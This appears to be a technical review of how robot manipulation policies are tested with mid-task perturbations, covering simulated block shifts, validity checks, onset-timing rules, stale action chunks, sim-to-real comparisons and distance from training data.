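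A script can place a block anywhere, including in mid-air or inside the gripper. When a change alters the scene's geometry, Zhang and colleagues check that the object has something to rest on, is inside the robot's workspace, is visible and does not collide with anything. Pakdamansavoji gives exact thresholds for most of his rules.

| Property | Rule in CALVIN-MAX | What could happen without the rule |
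|---|---|---|
| Support | The block's new place is on the surface where it already stood | It floats or falls |
| Spacing | It is at least 6 cm from other blocks | Blocks overlap, or the gripper can't fit between them |
| Visibility | At least 6 pixels of the target block show in the main camera | The policy has to find a block that it can't see |
| Visible effect | At least one camera image differs after the change | The script runs but changes nothing that the policy can see |
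| Contact | The change creates no new contact with the robot | The block appears against the arm and pushes it |
| Stability | Objects that the robot isn't holding move less than 5 mm while it stands still for 20 steps | A block topples or slides after the planned move |

Some of these thresholds are lenient. A block with only one corner in view could pass the 6-pixel rule. The checks also apply only at the moment of the change. Pakdamansavoji's distractor test is meant to change only what the policy sees, so the distractors, which are 50 g boxes, must not touch the robot when they appear. But the arm can still bump into them later and move them.

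Failed checks also affect which scenes remain in the test. Zhang and colleagues replace an invalid case with another of the same kind before they run any policy. Pakdamansavoji can't do this, because the position of the blocks at the fourth instruction depends on what the policy did during the first three. He works out the exact change separately for each policy and keeps cases that fail the checks, using their result from the undisturbed run.

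The script could not make a valid change in 20.3% of the physical cases, compared with 0.5% of the cases that changed only what the policy saw. Long moves are especially hard to place. At 9 and 12 cm, the target moved in only 29 to 41 of the 60 cases for each of three policies, although some of the missing cases were runs that never reached the point where the move was due. Scenes with room for a long move probably have more free space than average, so scores for large shifts may come from easier scenes than scores for small ones.

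**The judging function.** Even a valid scene can produce a wrong score if the judging function compares it with an outdated reference. CALVIN's function can count the experimenter's 6 cm shift, described earlier, as a completed push. It may also fail to recognise a lift if the script moves the block after the robot has lifted it.

Pakdamansavoji's repair updates the reference only for whatever the script moved, including that object's contacts. Every other object keeps its reference from the start of the instruction, so the robot still gets credit for what it did before the change. If the script pushes the arm while it is carrying a block, the block's reference position shifts by the distance the arm actually moved.

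In one case, an earlier, incomplete version of this update made FLOWER appear to lose 63 percentage points when the script pushed its arm while it was carrying a block. With the corrected update, the loss was 1 point, so almost all of the apparent weakness came from a judging error.

A simple way to test the judging function is to make the change, keep the robot still and see whether the function registers a success. Pakdamansavoji describes a 30-step hold of this kind as a requirement for changes that move an object or the robot, but his supplement says he ran it only once, on a 12 cm shift. The function registered a false push with the old reference and none with the updated one. The 20-step check in the table runs routinely on changes that place or move an object, but it measures whether objects stay still, not whether the function judges success correctly. Since the longer hold takes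 only 30 steps and needs no policy, a team could run it on every case.

None of these rules guarantees that a robot could still complete the task, so Pakdamansavoji reviewed 400 changed scenes from FLOWER's runs. In 240 of them, the script had moved the target or its destination or added an obstacle. The rest were 54 arm pushes, 26 dropped blocks and 80 visual changes. For each scene, he saw the instruction and the images from both cameras just before and just after the change, but not whether FLOWER had succeeded, and judged whether a competent robot could still finish.

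He marked 398 scenes as feasible, none as infeasible and two as unclear. In one unclear scene, the block had ended up deep inside a cabinet. In the other, a drawer had partly closed while the robot was carrying a block toward it. FLOWER completed the task in both scenes.

This is good evidence that the script rarely creates impossible tasks, but it covers one policy's runs and relies on a single judge, who had also designed the benchmark. A second judge would show how much the judgments depend on who makes them. The judge also saw images from both cameras, which is more information than some policies have. UniVLA, for example, sees only the main camera, so the block can be hidden from it even when the task is feasible in general.

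### Starting from a recorded failure

The scripts described so far interrupt a normal run. *LIBERO-RECOVER* describes a benchmark that starts after an error has occurred. Six kinds of policy attempted LIBERO tasks, and an AI model that can interpret video identified when each failed run went wrong. The benchmark stores the simulator's state from that moment. It contains 2,178 of these situations, such as a bowl that the gripper has knocked aside or a carton lying on its side.

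Each new rollout begins by restoring one of these states. The script then shifts every loose object by a random amount, up to 2 cm across the table, while drawers and stove knobs stay where they are. It also sets the gripper fully open or fully closed by running the simulation for a few steps with the arm holding still, so that the fingers move through the simulated physics instead of jumping. It then resets the controller's target to the arm's current position so the arm doesn't jerk at the first step. Each situation gets ten rollouts, five with the gripper open and five with it closed, and a fixed seed gives every policy the same shifts.

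The 1 cm drift that Pakdamansavoji found when restoring states in CALVIN would matter less in the recovery benchmark, which only requires every policy to start from the same place. Pakdamansavoji needs each run to match an earlier one exactly.

The drawback is that the policy under test starts with no history of its own. The arm is at rest, the queue is empty, and a different policy may have made the mistake. The benchmark includes images from before the failure for some tasks, but policies can run without them. The shift is therefore a change at reset that gives the policy an unusually difficult start. The test can show whether a policy can pick up a fallen carton, but not whether it would detect the carton falling during its own reach and abandon its plan.

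The policy GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 86.5% of ordinary LIBERO rollouts and 17.8% of rollouts from failure states. The original mistake, the 2 cm shift and the closed gripper all contribute to this gap, but the two scores can't show how much each one adds.

One experiment suggests that recovering from a recorded failure differs from recovering in the middle of a run. Adding human demonstrations of recovery to GR00T N1.5's training data raised its success from recorded failure states from 17.8% to 21.2%. Its success on ordinary tasks, where it has to deal with its own mistakes as they happen, rose only from 86.5% to 87.2%. The evidence is weak because both gains were small and the ordinary score includes runs in which nothing went wrong.

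### What the simulator leaves out

A scripted perturbation moves the block instantly to its new position, whereas a block pushed by hand slides there. How much this difference affects the policy's input depends on how often the policy receives an image. If it receives every camera image, a quick push by hand shows the block in a few intermediate positions, while the scripted move shows none. If it executes eight actions between images, it may receive no intermediate position in either case, so the jump imitates a push better for policies that receive images less often. For policies that also use earlier images, the jump may be harder to handle than a real push because the block's path gives no warning, or it may simply be unfamiliar because objects in the demonstrations never jumped.

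A simulator can move an object continuously. *LIBERO-Dynamic* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) places an invisible moving platform under the target, and friction carries the object along at 3, 6 or 9 cm per second. The gripper can lift the object off the platform, and the object can still collide with other things. The targets are already moving before the policy's first image, so this tests moving objects rather than a sudden change. But a script could start and stop the same platform mid-reach to slide the object 6 cm.

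The script moves the block directly, so the policy never sees a hand or a rod. This removes one of the two difficulties of a push by hand, and that alone may make a simulated score higher than a physical one. A team could add a simulated hand, but it would have to resemble a real one closely enough to affect the policy in the same way.

Simulators also leave out wear unless somebody programs it in. Over hundreds of physical trials, gripper pads lose their grip, dust builds up on the table and a camera mount can work loose. In a simulator, the block has the same friction in the first run and the thousandth. This makes tests more repeatable, but the simulated policy always regrasps after a shift with a gripper in perfect condition.

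**Time.** In most simulators the world stops while the policy computes its next actions. On a real robot, the block keeps moving and the arm may too. Ren and colleagues measured how long each policy takes to respond on one particular graphics processor and made the simulated world advance by that much before the new actions arrive. The number of steps is

delay in steps = response time × 20, rounded up,

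because their robot receives 20 commands per second. A policy that needs 147 milliseconds (0.147 seconds) gets a delay of three steps, or 150 milliseconds. The rounding hides some differences. Six policies in their main comparison needed between 56 and 93 milliseconds, and all of them got two steps.

Ren and colleagues ran the VLA π0.5 in a mode in which the robot stands still while it waits for new actions. Compared with instant computation, the delay reduced the success rate by 2.4 percentage points when the robot executed 16 actions per image. The loss was 25.3 points when it executed only two, because the robot stopped far more often while its target kept moving. An ordinary simulator leaves out this delay and therefore favours policies that take new images frequently.

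These losses come from targets that never stop moving. After a single shift, the block stays in its new place, so a robot that pauses to compute loses mainly time. A robot that continues its old actions while computing loses more, because it keeps moving toward the block's old place. If its arm moves at 20 cm per second and the policy takes 147 milliseconds to compute, the arm travels about 3 cm toward the old place after the camera has recorded the shift. The arm doesn't travel this extra distance in a simulator that stops the clock while the policy computes.

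### Whether simulated results match physical ones

Several teams have tested in both settings, but their results don't allow a direct comparison of a simulated perturbation with the same physical one.

Lee and colleagues come fairly close for visual changes. In simulation, they disrupted the camera images with four kinds of blur or with fog, on ten LIBERO tasks with 20 rollouts each. Their method raised the success rate of the VLA SmolVLA from 25% to 43% under Gaussian blur and from 46% to 54% under fog, an average gain of 13 percentage points. On the real arm, where they also used digital Gaussian blur and fog, the gain was the 0.15 in task progress reported earlier.

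The two gains can't be compared directly, because one is in task progress and the other in success rate, and because Lee and colleagues trained SmolVLA further on different tasks for the real robot. The blur and fog were software effects in both settings, so the similar gains suggest that the method also helps on real camera images, but they don't test whether a simulated disturbance behaves like a physical one. The physical disruptions on the real arm had no counterpart among the five simulated ones.

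Ren and colleagues also ran a small physical study with moving objects, using policies trained on real demonstrations. They compared ways of coordinating computation and movement, and the differences were consistent with those in simulation, although they varied between tasks. The result supports the conclusion that timing matters on real robots, but it does not show that a given policy would get the same score in simulation and on a real robot.

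There is even less evidence for moved objects. Shin and colleagues moved objects both in simulation and on real robots, but without the sizes of the real shifts, the simulated and real results can't be matched. Pakdamansavoji tested only in simulation and lists transfer to real robots as an open question.

*Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to measure agreement between simulation and reality, but reports no results from its planned experiments. One is the difference between a policy's simulated and real success rates in equivalent scenes. Another, mean maximum rank violation, measures errors in the simulator's ranking of policies. For each policy, it finds the largest difference in real performance from any policy the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies.

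In an invented example, three policies are tested after a 6 cm shift:

| | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 70% | 50% |
| Policy B | 60% | 55% |
| Policy C | 40% | 20% |

The simulator overestimates policies A, B and C by 20, 5 and 20 points, respectively. It ranks A above B, although B is 5 points better on the real robot. The largest ranking violation is 5 points for A, 5 for B and 0 for C, so the average is 3.3. A team that only wants to pick a good policy could accept this simulator, because its one ranking error would lead them to a policy that is 5 points worse. Its estimates are too inaccurate for a team that wants to know how often a robot will recover.

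Yang and colleagues also suggest comparing the robot's paths, since equal success rates can hide different behaviour. After a shift, the simulated arm might turn toward the new place immediately while the real arm reaches for the old one, misses and tries again.

Comparisons between simulated and real perturbation tests should include how much the shift lowers performance as well as the final score. A simulator could match a policy's real success rate when nothing moves and still badly underestimate the drop when the block moves. The most direct experiment would run the same trained policy in simulation and on the real robot. A team would film the block during a physical push, make the simulated block follow the recorded path, and run the undisturbed control in both settings. If the drop were much smaller in simulation, a physical null control would show how much of the difference comes from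 the hand.

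## Choosing the moment of the perturbation

A team that can move a block exactly 6 cm still has to decide when to move it. Moving the block early leaves the arm time to change course, while moving it just before the gripper closes leaves almost none.

### Five kinds of onset rule

The simplest rule is to apply the perturbation at the same time step in every run. This requires no measurement of the scene and works the same way in a simulator and on a real robot. But the robot may be at a different stage of the task in each run. At step 50, for example, a fast arm may already be holding the block while a slow one is still far from it.

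A team can run the policy undisturbed, note how long it takes, and then perturb a later run at a random point between, say, 30% and 70% of that time. Using a separate reference run for each policy adjusts for differences in speed, and the randomness makes it harder to tune a policy to a known moment. Lee and colleagues had a similar concern when they tested how policies adapt to visual disruptions, and gave the policies no information about the type or timing of the disruption.

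This rule works badly when the reference run fails, because a failed run usually continues to the time limit. With a limit of 520 steps, the perturbation would come between steps 156 and 364, when a successful run might already be over. Using only successful reference runs avoids this, but the team then tests a weak policy only on the starting scenes that are easy for it.

**Distance to the object.** The change happens when the gripper first comes within a set distance of the object. Zhang and colleagues use 18 cm for all eight of their kinds of change. Pakdamansavoji uses 6 cm for most changes, but inserts obstacles earlier so that they lie in the arm's path. He chose 6 cm by trying the rule on 944 instructions from sequences kept out of the benchmark. At that distance, the median onset came 46% of the way through the instruction, but the onset can come much earlier or later for a particular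 task or policy.

The trigger distance also depends on the points it is measured between. Pakdamansavoji measures from the centre of the gripper's tool to the smallest box that encloses the object with sides parallel to the simulator's axes. Measuring to the middle of a 20 cm wide drawer instead would add up to 10 cm. Turning the object can also change the distance, since a square block 5 cm wide needs a box about 7 cm wide when turned 45°. A gripper coming from the side would then trigger the change about 1 cm earlier.

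A **phase rule** starts the perturbation when the task reaches a named stage. CALVIN-MAX has six such rules, and the one called "pre-grasp" is the 6 cm rule.

| Phase | When the change happens |
|---|---|
| Start | At the beginning of the instruction |
| Approach | The gripper's distance to the object has fallen by 25% |
| Pre-grasp | The gripper is within 6 cm of the object, or of the destination in placing and stacking tasks |
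| Contact | The robot first touches the object |
| Transport | The held block is more than 3 cm above its starting height |
| Place | After transport, the held block is within 6 cm of its destination |

The gripper can meet the pre-grasp condition before the approach condition, despite the order their names suggest. If it starts 7 cm from the block, it meets the pre-grasp condition at 6 cm and the approach condition only at 5.25 cm. Both rules wait until at least step 10. In CALVIN, each instruction begins wherever the previous one left the arm, so the gripper can already be within 6 cm of the next object. In those cases, the pre-grasp change comes after exactly 10 steps, as it would under a fixed-time rule. The contact rule does not distinguish a clean grasp from the gripper knocking the block sideways.

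**A person's judgement.** A person can notice signs that a distance measurement doesn't capture, such as the gripper opening and turning to match the block. But people also react to how a movement looks. If one policy moves smoothly and another hesitates, an operator who waits until the robot is clearly going for the block will probably push later in the hesitant policy's trials.

### The same rule can produce different tests

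Each rule keeps one quantity equal across policies and lets others vary. Suppose two arms start 60 cm from a block and move straight toward it at constant speed. The fast arm moves at 20 cm per second, reaches the block after 3 seconds and finishes the task after 6. The slow arm moves at 10 cm per second, reaches the block after 6 seconds and finishes after 10.

| Onset rule | Fast arm at the onset | Slow arm at the onset |
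|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds after the start | 10 cm away, arrives in 0.5 s | 35 cm away, arrives in 3.5 s |
| Halfway through its own undisturbed run | At the block | 10 cm away, arrives in 1 s |
| Gripper 6 cm from the block | 6 cm away, arrives in 0.3 s | 6 cm away, arrives in 0.6 s |
| 0.5 seconds before arrival | 10 cm away, arrives in 0.5 s | 5 cm away, arrives in 0.5 s |

Under the 6 cm rule, the slow arm has twice as long to respond. If it recovers more often, that could be because its policy corrects better or because it moves slowly. The rule in the last row gives both arms the same time but gives the fast arm twice the distance. No rule equalises both time and distance, so the choice depends on what the team wants to compare.

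Real policies also reach the onset at different times. In the visual tests where Pakdamansavoji could measure it, the 6 cm onset came a median of 28 steps into the instruction for the VLA OpenVLA-OFT and 66 steps for 3D Diffuser Actor. Part of this gap may come from the tasks, because each policy reached the onset in a different set of cases. Under CALVIN's limit of 360 steps, the later onset left 3D Diffuser Actor about 294 steps, compared with about 332 for OpenVLA-OFT.

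The direction from which the policy approaches the block also affects how hard the test is and whether it can take place at all. Suppose the block moves 6 cm to the right when the gripper is 6 cm away. If the gripper is directly above the block, the new distance is about 8.5 cm. If it is to the left, the distance doubles to 12 cm. If it is to the right, the block would land in the gripper, and a validity check like the one in CALVIN-MAX would reject the change.

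In CALVIN-MAX, even the perturbation can differ between policies, because the script computes it separately for each one. If two policies left a block in different places during earlier instructions, the perturbation will move it from different starting positions to different end positions.

A distance rule can also fail to trigger the change at all if the gripper never comes close enough. Zhang and colleagues found one run that succeeded although the gripper never came within 18 cm of the object they were measuring to.

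### How action chunks hide the onset

Suppose a policy executes 20 actions for each image, at 10 actions per second, so it receives a new image every 2 seconds. If the block moves just before an image, the next action can respond to the move. If the block moves just after, the arm follows the old plan for up to 2 seconds and, at 20 cm per second, could travel 40 cm.

The delay makes the choice between 6 cm and 18 cm more important. If the block is equally likely to move at any point in the chunk, the policy waits between 0 and 2 seconds for the next image. With a 6 cm trigger, a gripper moving at 20 cm per second reaches the block's old position in 0.3 seconds, so the policy receives an image of the moved block before then in only 15% of runs. With an 18 cm trigger, the gripper takes 0.9 seconds and this rises to 45%. Real arms usually slow down near an object, which would raise both figures.

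Perturbing at a fixed time can favor one policy over another. If the block always moves after 40 actions, a policy that executes 20 actions per image has just finished its second chunk and receives a new image at once. A policy that executes 16 per image is halfway through its third chunk and still has to execute eight actions chosen before the block moved. More runs won't remove this advantage, because the delay is the same every time.

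The exception in the pre-grasp rule has the same effect. When the gripper starts close to the object, the change comes after exactly 10 steps. CALVIN resets the policy at the start of each instruction, so the chunks always begin at step 0. FLOWER and MoDE execute 10 actions per image, so they have no actions left that were planned before the change, while X-VLA executes 20 and still has 10 left.

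One remedy is to spread the changes evenly over the chunk. Over 20 runs, the team could make the change after 1 action of the current chunk in the first run, after 2 in the second, and so on up to 20. But the gripper keeps moving while the team waits for the right action, and it passes the intended distance from the block, so a single run can't control both the position in the chunk and the distance. A team that prefers to keep the distance constant can instead record how many actions planned before the change were still left in each run, and compare the runs with few against those with many.

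### Measuring stale-action exposure

Zhang and colleagues measured stale-action exposure, the number of old actions the robot executes after the change, for six policies. Two of them, Cosmos-Policy and Fast-WAM, are world-action models (policies built on models that predict video). The last column below gives the expected average if the change were equally likely to come at any point in the chunk. A simulator makes the change between two actions, so a policy that executes n actions per image has between 0 and n − 1 old actions left, with an average of (n − 1)/2.

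| Policy | Actions per image | Median exposure | Average exposure | (n − 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 5 | 2 | 2.02 | 2.0 |
| VLA-JEPA | 7 | 3 | 2.96 | 3.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 8 | 4 | 3.59 | 3.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 8 | 4 | 3.60 | 3.5 |
| Fast-WAM | 16 | 7 | 7.24 | 7.5 |
| Cosmos-Policy | 16 | 7 | 7.47 | 7.5 |

The measured averages are within 0.3 of the formula's values for all six policies. The 18 cm trigger therefore seems to fall at an almost random point in the chunk, which helps make the test fair. It also means that a policy's average exposure adds little to knowing how many actions it executes per image. The number of stale actions in each run is more useful, because a team can check whether runs with more of them fail more often.

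Stale actions can also help after a visual disruption, as X-VLA's lower score without its queue suggested. At 1,000 moments just after a disruption began, Lee and colleagues compared the unexecuted part of the chunk predicted before the disruption with a new chunk predicted from the disrupted image. They measured how far each was from the chunk the policy would have predicted from a clean image. The median distance was 0.643 for the old actions and 1.294 for the new ones.

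Zhang and colleagues found 84 cases in which a policy succeeded both without a camera shift and with the shift in place from the start, but failed when the shift came mid-task. In 13 of these cases, the robot failed without executing any stale actions.

CALVIN-MAX provides similar evidence. Four of its ten policies execute one action per image, so they never have old actions waiting. After a change, these four lost between 4.4 and 9.9 percentage points. The other six, which execute between 5 and 20 actions per image, lost between 4.6 and 9.8. The policies also differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that chunks are harmless, but the four clearly lost performance even without a queue.

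A policy that executes a long chunk of actions can succeed without ever receiving an image of the change. For example, X-VLA's 20-action chunks are sometimes long enough to finish a short CALVIN instruction. In about 4% of its cases, the instruction ended after the change but before the policy received another image. Counting a success of this kind as a recovery would be misleading.

### Asking the policy for new actions more often

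If stale actions were the main cause of the losses, taking new images more often should reduce the losses. Zhang and colleagues tested this with four policies by varying the query interval (the number of actions the robot executes before the policy receives a new image). They ran each setting on the same 800 test cases, with and without the change. The table shows how many percentage points of success each policy lost after the change.

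| Actions per image | X-VLA | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1 | 13.0 | 19.4 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 21.0 | 13.1 | 18.0 | 22.4 |
| 8 | 22.9 | 12.8 | 17.9 | 19.6 |
| 12 | 23.0 | – | 12.2 | 20.4 |
| 16 | 21.1 | – | 15.4 | 18.0 |

The loss never closed in any of the 18 settings. The π0.5 results are the most informative, because its losses were almost identical at all three intervals. By the formula above, its average exposure should have risen from 0.5 actions at the shortest interval to 3.5 at the longest, yet the loss stayed at about 13 points. (The two missing settings are longer than the 10 actions that π0.5 predicted at a time in this experiment.)

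X-VLA lost the fewest points at the shortest interval, 11.1, but its success rate had little room to fall because it succeeded in only 21.9% of those runs without any change. After the change it succeeded in 10.8% of runs at that interval, compared with 39.2% at the longest interval, where it lost 21.1 points. Frequent queries made this policy much worse at the ordinary task, which a ranking by loss alone would not show.

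The best interval also differed between policies. After the change, GR00T N1.7 did best with 12 actions per image (53.2%) and Fast-WAM with eight (28.0%), while X-VLA and π0.5 did best at the longest interval tested. GR00T did only 1.8 points better with 12 actions than with eight, which is about the random error expected from 800 runs.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of stale actions. Changing the interval also changes how the robot moves before the perturbation, so the robot is in a different position when the same perturbation occurs. For X-VLA and GR00T N1.7, Zhang and colleagues shortened the predicted chunk along with the interval. They did not retrain the policies for the new settings. The losses are averages over eight kinds of perturbation, so harm from stale actions after the target moves could cancel out a benefit after image noise. More frequent images were still not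 enough to remove the loss for these policies.

### Moving the onset through the task

Most tests use a single onset rule, so they can't show whether an earlier or later change would have been harder. Pakdamansavoji explored this with three policies by adding noise to 10% of the main camera image. The noise started at each of six phases in turn, with 100 cases per phase, and stayed on once it began.

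All three policies lost 6 to 15 points when the noise began at the start of the instruction, 4 to 10 when it began just before the grasp, and at most 3 when it began after contact. This fits the idea that the camera matters most while the arm is still finding the object. The table gives the change in success, in percentage points, for tasks that involve a block, and omits the place phase, which occurs only in other tasks.

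| Noise begins at | FLOWER | MoDE | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −6.8 | −22.7 | −25.0 |
| Approach | +3.1 | 0.0 | −3.1 |
| Pre-grasp | −6.7 | −11.1 | −8.9 |
| Contact | −2.4 | −2.4 | −4.8 |
| Transport | 0.0 | +1.0 | −2.0 |

The approach row shows how uncertain these numbers are. Noise that begins during the approach is usually still there when the gripper nears the block, so it should do at least as much damage as noise that begins at the pre-grasp moment, but all three policies lost less from it. The most likely explanation is that each phase used a different set of test sequences and mix of tasks, and 100 cases are too few to average out those differences. With that sample size, a true loss of 10 points could easily be measured as 4 or 16.

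The reported losses are also smaller because the noise never began in some cases, which kept their undisturbed results. It began in only 49 to 96 of the 100 cases, depending on the policy and phase, with the fewest at transport. If it began in 49 cases and the loss among them was 6 points, the reported loss would be only about 3. Noise that begins late also affects fewer steps, and Pakdamansavoji didn't run these cases with the noise in place from the start, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the timing from that of the noise itself. He treats the results as exploratory.

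The pattern may not apply to other changes. When the target moved, FLOWER lost between 6 and 9 points at every phase tested, and the loss did not clearly shrink later in the task. The test covered only four phases because a script can't move the target across the table while the robot is carrying it. A test that uses only late onsets might therefore make a policy look robust to image noise without showing much about moved objects. A team with time for two onsets could test one early in the reach and one just before the grasp, and report the two scores separately.

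### Triggering the change on a real robot

Rules for timing perturbations in simulation rely on privileged state, information that the simulator has but the policy doesn't receive, such as exact positions and contacts. Pakdamansavoji takes the perturbation's onset from a recorded undisturbed run. A physical robot can't repeat such a run exactly, so its trigger has to work live, from sensors.

| Rule | What the simulator supplies | What can replace it on a real robot |
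|---|---|---|
| Fixed time | Step count | The robot controller's clock |
| Distance | Exact positions of gripper and object | Gripper position calculated from the joint angles, and a marked starting place or a camera that tracks the object |
| Contact | A list of touching objects | A force sensor in the wrist, or a rise in the gripper motor's current |
| Transport | Height of the block | Height of the gripper while its fingers stay apart by the width of the block |
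| Place | Distance from block to destination | Gripper position and a marked destination |

Testers can usually copy the distance rule without a tracking camera, because the block normally stays where they put it until the perturbation. A mark on the table gives the block's position, and the joint angles give the gripper's. A camera is needed only if the robot might knock the block before the trigger. The calculated gripper position has to use the same reference point as the marks. If it is 1 cm off along the direction of approach, every perturbation starts with the gripper 1 cm too near the block or too far from it.

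Contact is harder to detect. A light touch may not register on a wrist sensor, while a sudden acceleration of the arm can look like a touch. A team can set the detection threshold by recording the sensor's readings during undisturbed runs and checking on video when the gripper touched the block.

Every physical trigger also has a delay. If the program needs 0.05 seconds to detect the position and a motorised platform needs 0.1 seconds to start, a gripper moving at 20 cm per second travels 3 cm in between. To start the move at 6 cm, the program should trigger at 9 cm. In general,

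trigger distance = intended distance + gripper speed × delay.

Measuring the gripper's speed during the run makes this work for both fast and slow policies, as long as the gripper doesn't brake sharply during the delay. Triggering the perturbation at a set fraction of the run is less exact on hardware, because the program can only estimate the current run's length from earlier runs.

Measuring stale-action exposure on a robot requires the program that runs the policy to log when it receives each image and how many actions are left in the queue. If another computer controls the platform, the two computers' clocks have to agree. At 10 actions per second, a clock difference of 0.1 seconds changes the count by one action.

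The time of a log entry can differ from the time the picture was taken, because cameras and networks add delay. An image that arrives just after the block moves may still show it in the old place. Zhang and colleagues' program records both the change and the first request for new actions after it. On a real robot, a tester can find the matching moment by saving the images the policy receives and looking for the first one in which the block has moved.

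## Size relative to the training distribution

A 6 cm shift can put the block where many demonstrations had it or where none did. A team therefore also needs to state the size of the shift relative to the training distribution, meaning the range and frequency of situations in the data the policy learned from.

### What the training data can contain

A perturbation can be ordinary by one of these references and new by another.

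| Reference | What it contains | What to check after the block moves |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Where the objects and the arm were when each demonstration began | Did any demonstration begin with the block in its new place? |
| Visited states | Every combination of arm and object positions along the way | Was the gripper ever where it is now, relative to the block? |
| Disturbances and recoveries | Objects that moved or slipped mid-task, and the corrections that followed | Did the block ever move during a reach, and by how much? |

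Starting states are the easiest to collect because each demonstration has only one. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy to pick up a ball with a low-cost arm, then used the front camera's old recordings to work out where the ball started in every training episode.

At 30 images per second, a ten-second demonstration contains 300 visited states, but they all lie along one path. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, explains that training therefore covers the states that demonstrators reached, but not those that a policy reaches through its own errors. Even a slightly misaligned grasp can lead to an unfamiliar image, and a mid-task perturbation does so suddenly and on purpose.

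Ordinary demonstrations often contain few disturbances because they show the task going well. Some teams add disturbances deliberately, as Dong and colleagues did in simulation.

### Where the shift ends

If the demonstrators placed the block uniformly at random in a 20 cm square, its position has a standard deviation of 20/√12, or 5.8 cm, along each side. A 10 cm shift is then 1.7 standard deviations. The table shows four shifts of that size, all to the right.

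| Block starts | Block ends | Distance of the end point from the average position | Relation to the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the left edge | At the centre | 0 standard deviations | In the middle of the data |
| At the centre | At the right edge | 1.7 | On the boundary |
| 5 cm right of centre | 15 cm right of centre | 2.6 | 5 cm outside |
| At the right edge | 20 cm right of centre | 3.5 | 10 cm outside |

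Reporting the size of all four as "1.7 standard deviations" would be correct but would hide the difference between them, which the landing point shows.

Where the block lands can also make distance seem to matter when it doesn't. If the block starts at a random place in the square and always moves right, a 6 cm shift takes it outside in 30% of runs and a 10 cm shift in 50%. If a policy recovers in 80% of runs when the block lands inside the square and 20% when it lands outside, however far it moved, it scores 62% at 6 cm and 50% at 10 cm. The team would probably conclude that longer moves are harder, although the drop in this example comes entirely from the block landing outside the square more often.

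To separate the effects of shift length and end point, the team can choose the end point first and then a start at the desired distance from it. The team could test 6 cm and 10 cm shifts that end inside the square, and shifts of the same lengths that end 5 cm outside it, to see whether length or end point matters more.

### A familiar block and a familiar gripper in a new combination

Moving the block to a position inside the square can still create a situation that the demonstrations didn't cover. Suppose the demonstrators always moved the gripper sideways at a height of 25 cm until it was within 2 cm of the point above the block, and then lowered it straight down. In a test, the block starts at the left edge of the square and moves 10 cm to the centre when the gripper is 6 cm above it.

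The block's new position is the average one in the data. The gripper's position is also in the data, because the gripper reached it in every demonstration that began with the block at the left edge. But at that height, the gripper was never more than 2 cm from the block horizontally in any demonstration, so the 10 cm shift leaves it 8 cm from the nearest position relative to the block in the data. A 6 cm shift would leave it 4 cm away.

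The policy now has to move the gripper sideways near the table, which no demonstrator did. It may instead keep lowering the gripper and close the fingers, because in the demonstrations a low gripper was always about to grasp.

An unusual arm position can lower a policy's success rate even when nobody moves an object. In one test in *Beyond Imitation* (2026), the robot started from poses outside the training distribution. Three versions of the VLA π0.5, each trained by a different method, had succeeded about equally often from familiar poses, but the version fine-tuned only on real demonstrations did much worse from the new ones. Adding simulated variation to the training data made the drop smaller.

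A taxonomy of changes at reset does not capture this kind of combination. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines a task by a distribution of initial states, an instruction and a rule for success. A perturbation turns a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", into a different one. It is visual if the initial images change, semantic if the instruction changes, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. One perturbation can be several of these at once. For example, moving the carrot before the robot starts is both visual and behavioural.

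If the carrot moves during the reach, the initial images, the instruction and the success rule all stay the same. An expert would have to respond to the move, so a reader could interpret the behavioural category broadly enough to include it, but the category's definition does not include when the change happens or where the gripper is. The taxonomy's 22 kinds of change therefore leave mid-task perturbations unmeasured.

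Gao and colleagues measure changes from a base task instead of from the training data, because it is hard to characterise how a test relates to a large dataset and because rebuilding a scene from somebody else's data can introduce accidental changes. Their approach lets a team apply the same change to every policy. But a carrot 10 cm from its base position may be common in one policy's training data and absent from another's, so the same change can be a different test for each policy.

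### Four ways to calculate the distance

The simplest measure is the standardized distance along one axis,

z = |x − average| / standard deviation,

where x is the block's new position. Using the length of the shift in place of the distance from the average produces the error in the 20 cm example. Even with the landing point, the meaning of z depends on the shape of the data. If positions follow a bell curve, about 5% of them lie more than two standard deviations from the average. In the 20 cm square, none do, because two standard deviations is 11.5 cm and the data end at 10 cm.

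Treating each axis separately can also hide correlations between axes. Suppose the demonstrated positions form a diagonal strip, with a standard deviation of 6 cm along the strip and 2 cm across it. A 6 cm move away from the average position is 0.95 standard deviations on each axis, whether it goes along the strip or across it.

**Mahalanobis distance** accounts for this by using how the coordinates vary together:

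D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here x is the coordinates of the new position, μ is the average coordinates in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how closely it varies with the others. In the strip example, D is 1 for the move along the strip and 3 for the move across it. Dong and colleagues found a similar shape in their ordinary simulated demonstrations, where the object positions formed an elongated pattern concentrated at the centre of the workspace.

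Mahalanobis distance is still measured from a single average, as if the points formed one cloud. If half of the demonstrations have the block at one spot and half have it 20 cm away, the average lies at the empty midpoint. A block placed there gets a distance of 0, while a block at either demonstrated spot gets a distance of 1.

**Nearest-neighbour distance** avoids the average altogether:

r = distance to the nearest demonstrated position / typical distance between neighbouring demonstrations.

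The next table compares it with Mahalanobis distance for an assumed set of 100 demonstrations, spaced 2 cm apart on a regular grid in the 20 cm square.

| Block position | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest demonstration | Scaled by the spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the square | 0 | 1.4 cm | 0.7 |
| Corner of the square | 2.5 | 1.4 cm | 0.7 |
| 14 cm right of the centre, outside the square | 2.4 | 5.1 cm | 2.5 |

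By Mahalanobis distance, the corner is slightly more unusual than the point 4 cm outside the data. Nearest-neighbour distance separates them correctly.

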